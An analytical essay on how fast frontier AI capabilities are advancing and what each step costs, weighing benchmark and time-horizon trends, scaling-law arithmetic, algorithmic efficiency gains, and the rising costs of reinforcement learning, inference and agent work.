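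Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, rose sharply within six months. When the test was released in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test's neutral harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it scored 99.9% with another harness, designed for the developer's own system.

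Which change was larger depends on the unit. New models added 62 percentage points over six months, and the change of harness added 37. If we treat the scores as success rates and apply the logistic curve behind the ECI, the new models added 5.8 units and the harness 6.4. On that scale, OpenAI's software added more in one day than new models had since March, but the harness figure is very sensitive to small errors because the score of 99.9% is so close to the ceiling.

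GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's latest release, came out on 17 November, eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's own results, which put the new model 5.2 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, and 6.2 points ahead on an internal test of longer projects. Only these point gains are available so far, and without a longer record on the same tests, nobody can say whether eleven weeks was fast or slow for gains of that size.

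### Progress inside Anthropic

The ECI's frontier tracks the best public model from any company, so it can miss a change within one laboratory. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A step of a given size on this index now takes about half as long.

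Epoch AI's public index shows no such change, partly because it leaves out unreleased models. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's data included three internal models better than any the public had seen. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks these internal models make it untenable to argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in pace, though he accepts that the public models alone could support that argument.

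Naam offers another explanation for part of the gap, that Anthropic was catching up with its competitors. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the frontier until it catches up, but catching up can't explain progress beyond what any competitor has achieved. METR also acknowledges that 2023 to 2025 may have been an unusually slow period to compare with, and that an index made of easily checked tasks could exaggerate the improvement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine it.

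### OpenAI's record of real research tasks

All these measures rely on designed tests. But in September 2026 OpenAI published a monthly record, from January to July, of how often its agents completed real research tasks of various lengths. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Naam read the charted rates as flat and took this as evidence that benchmark progress wasn't carrying over to work.

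OpenAI revised its method and extended the record in November. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These gains are hard to reconcile with a flat trend. Success varied by type of work, with agents succeeding on their own 79% of the time when monitoring training runs but only 25% when writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

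Naam now argues that growth is far slower than forecasters expected. He estimates that the 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Predictions based on the ECI are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than predicted by either METR's trend or *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid automation published in 2025.

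The size of the gap is weak evidence about the pace of progress. If the horizon on real work were always one thirty-third of the horizon on METR's suite, both would double in the same time, and the horizon on real work would lag by about five doublings, or 20 months at the recent rate. Only the June-to-October comparison helps show whether the horizon on real work is growing more slowly.

Naam's reading and OpenAI's can both be right because they concern different success rates. If we draw METR's curve through OpenAI's two success rates for March and again for October, taking three and six hours as rough midpoints, the 50% horizon rises from about 54 minutes to 2.4 hours, doubling every five months. But the curve also flattens, with β falling from 1.0 to about 0.66, because agents improved much more on long tasks than on short ones. The 80% horizon therefore rises only from about 13 minutes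 to 17.

This estimate is crude. Such a curve always fits two points exactly, so they can't show whether its shape is right. The 80% figures also lie far outside the range of the data. Researchers may have given agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

### Time per step on each measure

The step in each row below is defined in that row's own measure. The ECI row uses a step of five points because that corresponds to roughly one doubling of METR's 80% horizon.

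| Measure | One step | Earlier pace | Recent pace | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon | A doubling | About 7 months, 2019 to 2025 | 3 to 4 months, from 2024 to early 2026 | Shorter, then unreadable above 16 hours |
| ECI | 5 points | About 7.5 months, before April 2024 | About 4 months | Shorter after April 2024, steady since |
| Anthropic's internal index | A fixed gain | March 2024 to October 2025 as baseline | About half the baseline | Shorter |
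| OpenAI's research tasks, 50% success | A doubling | No earlier record | About 5 months | Unknown |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 80% success | A doubling | No earlier record | Well over a year, on the crude curve | Unknown |

On the three measures with a long enough record, steps have become shorter or held steady. Naam's case relies on the bottom row, where a step looks long compared with the forecasts. OpenAI's record would have to cover at least two successive doublings at 80% success to show that steps are getting longer, but its agents seem to have completed less than half of one doubling from March to October.

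## Training cost: how much more each step in capability takes

The pace of progress doesn't show what each step cost. Working that out requires knowing how error changes with compute, which researchers at OpenAI measured for language models in 2020, and how much developers have spent on successive models.

### Two scaling laws for pre-training

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They then measured each model's loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 6 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.25%, and a loss of 3 to one of 5%. Loss followed a power law in each of three resources:

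*L*(*N*) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076

*L*(*D*) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / *D*)^0.095

*L*(*C*) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / *C*)^0.050

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *C* the compute, in units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The parameter formula applies when data is ample, the data formula when the model is large enough, and the compute formula when the developer divides compute optimally between model size and data. Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by only about 5%. Kaplan and colleagues found that the compute formula held over eight orders of magnitude. They saw no sign of flattening at the top of that range, though they noted that the loss must flatten before it reaches zero.

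Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, disagreed with Kaplan and colleagues about how to divide extra compute between model size and training text. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues advised making the model 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that both should grow by about 3.2 times. They attributed the difference partly to the earlier team's smaller models and partly to its fixed training schedule, which made training on less text look less effective than it was. To test their advice, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an existing model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion parameters, was trained on more than four times its 300 billion tokens, and did better on a wide range of tasks.

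Their formula adds up three sources of error:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*E* is the irreducible error, the loss that even an ideal model would have. The other two terms are the errors from a limited model and from limited training. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later found that the published constants fitted the data badly. They reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the formula, which gave *E* = 1.82, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. Hoffmann's team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early.

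### Ord's calculation

In the Forethought essay, Ord calculates that halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. The exponent in the compute formula is 0.050, so compute has to grow by a factor of 2 to the power 1/0.05, which is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. He also reads the figure off OpenAI's chart, where the loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute rises from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹ units. By the same method, data has to grow as the 11th power of accuracy and parameters as the 13th.

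The arithmetic is correct, but whether difficulty compounds depends on what counts as a step. The same formula can produce all three patterns of rising difficulty.

| One step | Loss at each stage | Multiple of compute for each step | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the loss | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 1,000,000 each time | Steady multiplication |
| Cutting the loss by 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 315, then 3,300, then 1,000,000 | Compounding difficulty |
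| Raising accuracy (1 / loss) by 0.25 | 4, 2, 1.33, 1 | 1,000,000, then 3,300, then 315 | Rising cost |

A power law relates proportional changes to each other, so the top row is the most natural reading. On that reading, each step multiplies the resources needed by the same enormous factor. Ord's own description is close to the bottom row. He says resources grow polynomially with accuracy, which is better than exponentially, but objects that a 20th power is far beyond what computer scientists usually consider tractable.

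The middle row is also a reasonable choice. Cutting the loss by 1 always multiplies the typical probability of the right token by about 2.7, so someone who cares about that probability could treat these cuts as equal. The formula alone doesn't determine which unit tracks usefulness.

### The error that compute cannot remove

Ord's calculation uses total loss, including *E*, the part that no model can remove. If *E* is 1.82, a model whose loss is already below about 3.6 can never halve that loss, at any cost. The million-fold multiple therefore cannot apply to each successive step. A better-defined step is halving the loss above *E*.

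When a developer balances model size and training data in Hoffmann's formula, removable loss falls as compute to the power −αβ / (α + β). With the corrected constants, that exponent is −0.178. Gundlach and colleagues subtracted a loss floor of 1.9 before fitting their own small transformers, and measured an exponent of −0.093.

| Fit | Which loss | Exponent | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
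| Kaplan and colleagues | Total | 0.050 | 1,000,000 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Removable | 0.093 | 1,700 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, original constants | Removable | 0.154 | 90 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, corrected constants | Removable | 0.178 | 49 times |

The choice of step reduces the multiple from a million to between 50 and 1,700. That range is still wide, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that Hoffmann's team used different data and a different tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Estimates of the floor also matter. When *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted six Pythia models, leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two.

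The floor also explains much of the bend in Hoffmann's curve of loss against compute. Ord reads the bend as worse than a power law, and he is right about total loss. With the corrected constants, lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.1 takes about 5 times the compute, from 2.1 to 2.0 about 12 times, and from 2.0 to 1.9 about 85 times. A loss of 1.8 is impossible because it is below the floor. The rising multiples look like compounding difficulty, although the cut to 1.9 already goes beyond the losses in Hoffmann's chart.

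But a formula with a floor must produce a curve that bends, even if the loss above the floor follows a perfect power law and each halving of it takes the same multiple of compute. The bend is evidence of a limit to how predictable text is, and little evidence of how hard it is to make a model more capable.

Some evidence suggests that the curve for removable loss bends as well. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, trained transformers with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters and fitted a floor plus two power laws with different exponents. The power law that shrinks more slowly dominates at large scale, so each halving of removable loss takes a larger multiple than the one before. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local descriptions of the range that researchers have measured.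 *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) confines the power law to a middle range, between a plateau where the model has too little data to learn from and the floor.

### Small changes in error, large changes in ability

Buyers care about what a model can do rather than its loss, and a small improvement in predicting tokens can matter a great deal for a task that needs many correct tokens in a row. For example, a model that gets each digit right 50% of the time correctly answers 6% of addition problems with four-digit answers. At 75% per digit it answers 32% correctly, and at 95%, 81%.

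Our World in Data gives three-digit addition as an example of an ability that language models gained almost at once when they reached a certain size. It also notes some researchers' objection that such sudden leaps depend largely on the measure. In the addition example, a chart of correct answers would show a leap where a chart of correct digits shows steady improvement.

This weakens the case that a flattening loss curve means stalling ability, but doesn't reverse it, because a given cut in loss may also bring no improvement that users notice. The most direct test is by Whitfill and colleagues, who found that in the Llama and Qwen models each doubling of the time horizon took a roughly constant multiple of compute, with some flattening at the top.

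### Compute from GPT-2 to the models of 2026

The GPT models form the longest series from one developer.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 4 × 10²¹ | |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 75 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 67 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | About 2 × 10²⁶ | About 10 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | Likely less than GPT-4.5 | Likely below 1 |

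The corrected Hoffmann formula gives a rough estimate of the loss achievable with these amounts of compute. The best possible models trained with the compute of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 would have had removable losses of about 0.38, 0.18 and 0.08. Each 70-fold increase in compute slightly more than halved the removable loss, so on this measure OpenAI took two equal steps, each with nearly the same multiple of compute. Total loss fell less than half as much in the second step as in the first.

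These losses assume an ideal balance of parameters and training tokens, and GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, was far from it. The GPT-4 figure is also an extrapolation well beyond Hoffmann's experiments. With Gundlach's exponent, a 70-fold increase would remove only about a third of the removable loss.

The figure for GPT-4.5 assumes that it used ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, as tmychow reports in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. Many people took GPT-4.5 as a sign that scaling had stopped working. To check, tmychow used the benchmark scores of eight Llama 3 models to estimate how much ten times the compute should improve performance. Meta released these models within eight months of each other, so they differ mainly in size. GPT-4.5 matched or beat the estimate. Leaving aside the engineering difficulty of such a large run, the gain from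 the extra compute seems to have been about what the trend implied.

That return no longer looked attractive because a cheaper method had become available. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to new reinforcement learning methods that let OpenAI match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. OpenAI applied them to a smaller model because it faced pressure from competitors and the methods were not ready for a model of GPT-4.5's size. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the old trend, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer.

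GPT-5 nonetheless outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, so a step in capability can take less compute in the final run than the step before it. However, Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included. It cites a projected rise in OpenAI's spending on research compute from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

The break in the series extended beyond OpenAI. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its compute, while the largest runs grew fivefold a year. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Despite its enormous size, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth did not clearly beat its best competitors.

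Comparisons across companies are also limited because, for several models, including Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* infers training compute from benchmark scores. These estimates can't show how much capability a given amount of compute produces, because they already assume a relationship between the two.

Only outsiders' guesses are available for the training compute of the leading models of 2026. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* assumes 300 megawatts of power, enough for about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running them for three months at 40% of their peak speed gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the post gives about 10²⁷ as a reasonable figure for Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud. Another forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, also uses 1.3 × 10²⁷. If that is right, the largest models took about 65 times as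 much compute as GPT-4 did three years earlier, close to the old multiple between GPT generations. But the power, duration and efficiency are all assumptions. Two months at 30% of peak speed would give half as much compute, and six months at 50% would give two and a half times as much.

### What the runs cost in dollars

At Epoch AI's illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, running the 200,000 chips in the guess about Mythos for three months would cost about $0.9 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train and expects that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less. Anthropic's chief executive has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train".

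Estimates of how fast training cost grows depend on which models they include. An Epoch AI study, reproduced by the Longterm Wiki, covers 45 models that were among the ten largest when released, and finds that cost grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016. Epoch AI's figure of 3.5-fold a year covers frontier language models since 2020. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) tracks only the most expensive run up to each date, and finds that this record has risen about tenfold since GPT-4, or roughly twofold a year up to July 2026. The record leaves out runs whose cost nobody has estimated, so it may be too low for 2026.

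One step in capability, meaning five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index or roughly one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon, has taken about four months since April 2024. That is about three steps a year, so a cost that grows by a factor of *s* each year grows by about the cube root of *s* with each step.

| Which cost | Growth per year | Multiple per five-point step |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research compute, 2024 to 2025 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
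| Most expensive training run since GPT-4 | About 2 | 1.3 |
| Frontier language model runs since 2020 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| All of Anthropic's compute | 4 | 1.6 |

Before April 2024, a five-point step took about seven and a half months. If training costs were already growing 3.5-fold a year, each step in that period multiplied the cost by about 2.2, compared with 1.5 now. The multiple has fallen, whereas it would have risen if difficulty were compounding.

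This comparison depends on the index's choice of unit and on using a single growth rate for both periods. Part of the improvement since 2024 came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at each use, and the price of a final training run leaves out most of their cost. The Anthropic row includes that spending, but it also includes the cost of serving a fast-growing number of customers, which isn't a cost of reaching the next step.

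The multiples in this table are also far smaller than those from the scaling laws, because they reflect gains from cheaper chips and better algorithms. Ord's calculation holds the algorithms fixed.

### How fast algorithms have improved

The standard estimate, from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, is that the compute needed for a fixed performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold saving each year. They added terms to Hoffmann's formula that let each parameter and each token count for more as the years pass, then fitted it to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Their 90% interval for the halving time runs from 2 to 22 months, equivalent to a saving of between 64-fold and 1.5-fold a year.

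Over nine years, the central estimate compounds to a saving of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues caution that they never directly observed a gain of even 10,000-fold. Epoch AI warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that relaxing some assumptions behind such estimates can change them by almost a factor of ten.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reconstruct the total compute saving from individual innovations. They removed one innovation at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed. Most innovations saved less than a factor of two, and their savings overlapped. Together, the tested changes, including the move from the LSTM to the transformer, cut compute 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying the individual savings would have given 21.7-fold. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023 raised the total to 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic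 scale, 88% of the gain came from switching to the transformer and from Hoffmann's rebalancing of model size and training data.

Better data may also explain some of the progress in pretraining. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared successive model designs, from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2, with successive collections of training text. Data made the larger difference, though they call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less. Better text also complicates the scaling laws, because loss is only comparable between models that predict the same text.

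All these estimates cover only pre-training, so they exclude gains from the reasoning methods behind GPT-5. If those methods did cut the pre-training compute needed by a factor of ten, that saving equals more than two years of progress at Ho's rate.

### Whether algorithms lower the constant or the exponent

Ord's point is that better algorithms leave the multiple between steps unchanged. In a power law, this means they lower the constant in front and leave the exponent unchanged. If an innovation instead raised the exponent, say from 0.080 to 0.093, the multiple for each halving of the removable loss would fall from 5,800 to 1,700, and the saving would grow with every step.

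Most of the evidence since 2017 favours Ord. Gundlach and colleagues removed the later improvements in activation functions, normalisation, position encoding and learning schedules from a modern transformer, and the exponent stayed nearly identical. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) likewise cites recent studies in which most modelling and training techniques shift the error but leave the exponent unchanged.

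The transformer is the main exception. Its advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels to an extrapolated 352-fold at 2023 levels. Hoffmann's rebalancing also saved more at larger scale, although it didn't simply change the exponent.

Training methods may still hold gains of this kind. An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, and Ferbach and colleagues designed one whose memory of past adjustments lengthens as training goes on. The standard optimiser needed up to 1.4 times as much compute to reach the same loss, and for the best variants the gap widened as models grew. Gundlach and colleagues had found no such effect when they compared two older optimisers. It is unclear whether the gap would keep widening at frontier scale, since Ferbach's largest model had only 2.6 billion parameters.

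Ho and colleagues also fitted versions of their formula in which the exponents change over time, and these predicted held-out models about as well as the fixed-exponent version. The historical record alone therefore doesn't settle whether the exponents have changed. The measured rate of progress also depends on which architecture is the baseline. In Gundlach's extrapolation, modern transformers that activate only part of the network for each token gain about 63% a year in efficiency relative to the LSTM but keep a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer.

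Ord acknowledges that someone may still find a learning method with much better returns to scale, since people learn to reason from far less text than a language model needs. Researchers could easily overlook such a method, because an algorithm with a better scaling exponent may have little or no advantage in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute would make these algorithms harder to discover and to use.

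## The cost of reinforcement learning and of running the models

A developer pays for training only once, so the training cost per task falls as people use the model more. A $1 billion training run adds $1 to the cost of each task if the model does a billion tasks, and 10 cents if it does ten billion. The developer pays for inference on every task, so a model that costs 50 cents per task to run costs $500 million for a billion tasks and $5 billion for ten billion.

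Reinforcement learning makes reasoning models more expensive to train, and their longer reasoning makes each answer more expensive to produce. How much harder the next step gets depends partly on whether it comes from more reinforcement learning or from longer reasoning.

### What RL and longer reasoning buy

Toby Ord's estimate starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which plot accuracy on AIME, a school mathematics contest, against RL compute and against inference compute. The compute axes are logarithmic and unnumbered, but Ord judges that each spans a factor of about 100. Over that range, accuracy rose from about 33% to 66% with more RL and from about 20% to 80% with more inference. The RL line is half as steep, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times the RL compute or 100 times the inference compute.

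The factor of two also holds on the logistic scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, where going from 20% to 80% is a gain of 2.8 units and going from 33% to 66% is a gain of 1.4. OpenAI's chart for o3, the next reasoning model, fits too, with accuracy on a version of the same contest rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL. As a rule of thumb, Ord treats ten times as much RL as equivalent to about three times as much inference.

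Models learn slowly from RL because they receive a grade only after a whole attempt, whereas pre-training corrects them at every token. Much of what they learn from RL is how to use longer reasoning. In Ord's reading of the o1 data, RL improved performance modestly at a fixed answer length, and most of the improvement came from enabling the model to work productively through chains of reasoning about 30 times longer.

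The early gains were still cheap because developers started with so little RL. The table follows Ord's reasoning and holds pre-training compute fixed.

| RL compute relative to pre-training | Total training compute (pre-training = 1) | Multiple of the previous total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Equal | 2 | 1.8 |
| 10 times | 11 | 5.5 |
| 100 times | 101 | 9.2 |

If every tenfold increase in RL produces the same gain, successive steps multiply the total cost by 1.1, then 1.8, then 5.5. Difficulty therefore compounds at first, but once RL makes up nearly all of the cost, the multiple settles at ten.

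Suppose a developer spends $500 million on pre-training and $1 billion a year on inference. Raising RL from 1% to 10% of pre-training costs $45 million, while tripling inference for the same gain adds $2 billion a year. Raising RL from parity with pre-training to ten times as much costs $4.5 billion, so longer reasoning may now be cheaper. In October 2025 Ord thought xAI had already reached parity when it trained Grok 4, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far off. He concluded that cheap RL scaling was nearly over and that developers would have to rely on inference.

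Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, agrees that more inference often looks more efficient than more RL on tasks a model can solve by thinking longer. It also agrees that the new tasks RL makes possible tend to need longer outputs. But it gives the figure of 10,000 little weight, because Ord read the slopes off a few points on charts with unlabelled axes.

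Epoch AI also expects that RL methods have improved since o1 and o3. When those models came out, RL was a small part of the training cost, so OpenAI had little reason to make it cheaper. In one study of RL scaling, the better of two algorithms had more than twice the slope of the other. If the slope of OpenAI's RL line doubled, the increase in RL compute needed to go from 20% to 80% would fall from 10,000 times to 100 times. That study used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it can't show that OpenAI has achieved this, but it does show that the 10,000-fold figure is specific to particular algorithms from 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI has no newer curve to replace it.

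### What an agent costs per hour of work

METR's time horizon doesn't account for cost. METR tries to measure the best a model can do, so it lets the agent keep working until its success rate stops improving, and sometimes spends many times more than is needed to reach that point. In December 2025, Ord tried to estimate these costs in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, using a chart that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5. The chart shows how each model's time horizon grows as the agent spends more.

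He measures hourly cost, which is the cost of attempting a task at the model's 50% time horizon divided by the length of that horizon. If an agent succeeds on half of the tasks that take people two hours, and each attempt costs $20, its hourly cost is $10.

Both axes of METR's chart are logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. For each model, Ord drew the cheapest such line that touched the model's curve and called the point of contact the sweet spot. The average cost per hour is lowest there. Below the sweet spot, a 10% rise in spending lengthens the horizon by more than 10%, and above it by less. Ord describes it as the point where marginal returns begin to diminish, but strictly they begin to diminish a little earlier. He put the saturation point where the curve's slope has fallen to a tenth, so that 10% more spending lengthens the horizon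 by only 1%. He acknowledges that the choice of a tenth is somewhat arbitrary.

| Model | Where on its curve | Hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of the final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Tasks of about 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Tasks of about 2 hours | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | Full horizon, about 1.5 hours | $350 |
| Human software engineer | Best rate | $120 |

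The GPT-5 rows show how quickly returns can fall within one model. A 45-minute task costs about $10 and a two-hour task about $240, so a horizon 2.7 times as long costs about 25 times as much, which is close to a tenfold increase for every doubling.

Ord found that models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, at both their sweet spots and their saturation points. He calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that some models already cost nearly as much per hour as people. If so, METR's trend partly reflects higher spending, and agents will become affordable for a task some time after METR's chart shows they can do it.

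Ord lists several weaknesses in his analysis. The chart covers few models, and he did not plot hourly cost against release date or calculate a trend line, so the claim of exponential growth rests on a loose pattern. Some agents do not submit an answer until the budget is almost gone, which puts an upward kink at the end of their curves. METR's prices for the OpenAI models were estimates, and Ord suspects they may be several times too high. This especially weakens the comparison with human wages, because the $40, $120 and $350 figures are all for OpenAI models.

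### Larger tasks or more spending on the same task

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) that a rising cost per task may only mean that agents are taking on larger tasks. He proposes measuring an agent's cost as a share of what a person would charge for the same task. For example, an agent might do one-hour tasks for $6, which is 5% of a human engineer's $120. If its successor does four-hour tasks for $24, the cost per task has quadrupled but is still 5% of the engineer's $480, and the same gain could be repeated many times without agents becoming uneconomic. If the successor costs $240 per task, the share has risen to 50%, and another such gain would make the agent more expensive than the engineer.

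Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 left the share roughly unchanged, with exceptions such as the systems that won gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His charts use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but don't test it. Ord replied below the post that models' sweet spots can get more expensive per hour even when the newer model is better at every budget. He also pointed out that o1 does more than o3 or GPT-5 when the token budget is small, so newer OpenAI models are not always better at every budget.

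Ord conceded that his evidence is imperfect because METR produced its curves by cutting long runs short. An agent that expects a large budget may leave an essential part of the job until late. GPT-5 does this, so it looks worse at low spending than it would if METR had told it to finish cheaply. In a July note on measures of ability, METR (2026) likewise explains that stopping a run early is equivalent to giving a smaller budget only if the agent's choices never depend on how much work it expects to do. The curves therefore probably overstate what it costs to reach short horizons.

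Newer evidence is mostly closer to Greenblatt's view. METR's note quotes a 2026 study by McFadyen and colleagues, which compared successive models at different inference budgets and found that the gains came mainly from "greater task reach and reliability rather than improved efficiency". *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026), a review of the evidence written for METR, found that agents rarely succeed at a task while costing more than people. They generally either do it more cheaply or cannot do it at all. On that account, o3's $350 an hour is unusual or, given Ord's doubts about the prices, wrong.

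Cunningham's finding also implies that extra spending on an agent stops helping sooner than extra spending on people. METR (2026) has since measured this limit on one problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as a person given the same money. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR had six models start from an already highly optimised record and allowed up to $10,000 per run.

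METR estimated from interviews and other evidence that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1% of extra speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The six models' expenditure horizons, the amounts beyond which an engineer would have made more progress with the same money, ranged from zero to $3,300. The highest equals about 22 hours of an engineer's pay. METR stresses that the human figure is very uncertain, and doubling it would raise the models' horizons.

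### The price of a capability after it first appears

Epoch AI's main objection to Ord is that he looked only at models at the frontier when they came out, and so missed how quickly the same abilities get cheaper.

On the FrontierMath benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to answer roughly 27% of the problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. The number of tokens fell nearly ninefold, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. A threefold drop in eight months is equivalent to about fivefold a year.

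Epoch AI estimates that the price of having AI do a given task falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At the 10-fold rate, if building the web interface for a complex economic model first cost $50,000, it would cost $5,000 after a year and $500 after two. Developers lower the price by training small models on the reasoning of large ones, writing software that serves tokens more cheaply, teaching models to reason more briefly and buying better chips. Epoch AI warns that the fall may slow, since there is probably a size below which a model can't act as a capable general agent. Small models trained on the outputs of larger ones also tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, so the benchmark trend may overstate their ability.

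In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used the same data to measure the price of a fixed capability and the price of running frontier models. They calculated the price of running a whole benchmark from archived token prices and the number of tokens each model used. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the models that offered the best value. They attribute about 3-fold a year to better algorithms, after excluding the effects of cheaper chips and, by looking at openly available models, price competition. Over the same period, the price of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

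That rise can't come from longer tasks, because a benchmark's questions stay the same. By Greenblatt's definition it is a true increase in spending per task, although the newest models also answer more of the questions. Gundlach and colleagues compared how fast scores improved with and without holding the price of the test constant. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores improved about half as fast when the price was held constant. The difference was much smaller on AIME and on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. They suggest that RL improved performance in those two subjects without adding much to the cost of inference, which would be more hopeful for RL than Ord's result.

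At three five-point steps a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a 3- to 18-fold yearly increase in the price of running a frontier model works out to a 1.4- to 2.6-fold increase per step. The corresponding figure for frontier training runs was about 1.5.

Estimates of how fast a fixed capability gets cheaper depend heavily on the method.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Period | Fall in price per year |
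|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, FrontierMath example | A score of about 27% | April to December 2025 | About 5-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman | A level of performance on five benchmarks | Since 2023 | 13-fold |
| Zhu, per token | A capability score | January 2025 to July 2026 | About 40%, or 1.7-fold |
| Zhu, per completed task | A capability score | Parts of April 2025 to July 2026 | Unclear, could be a rise |

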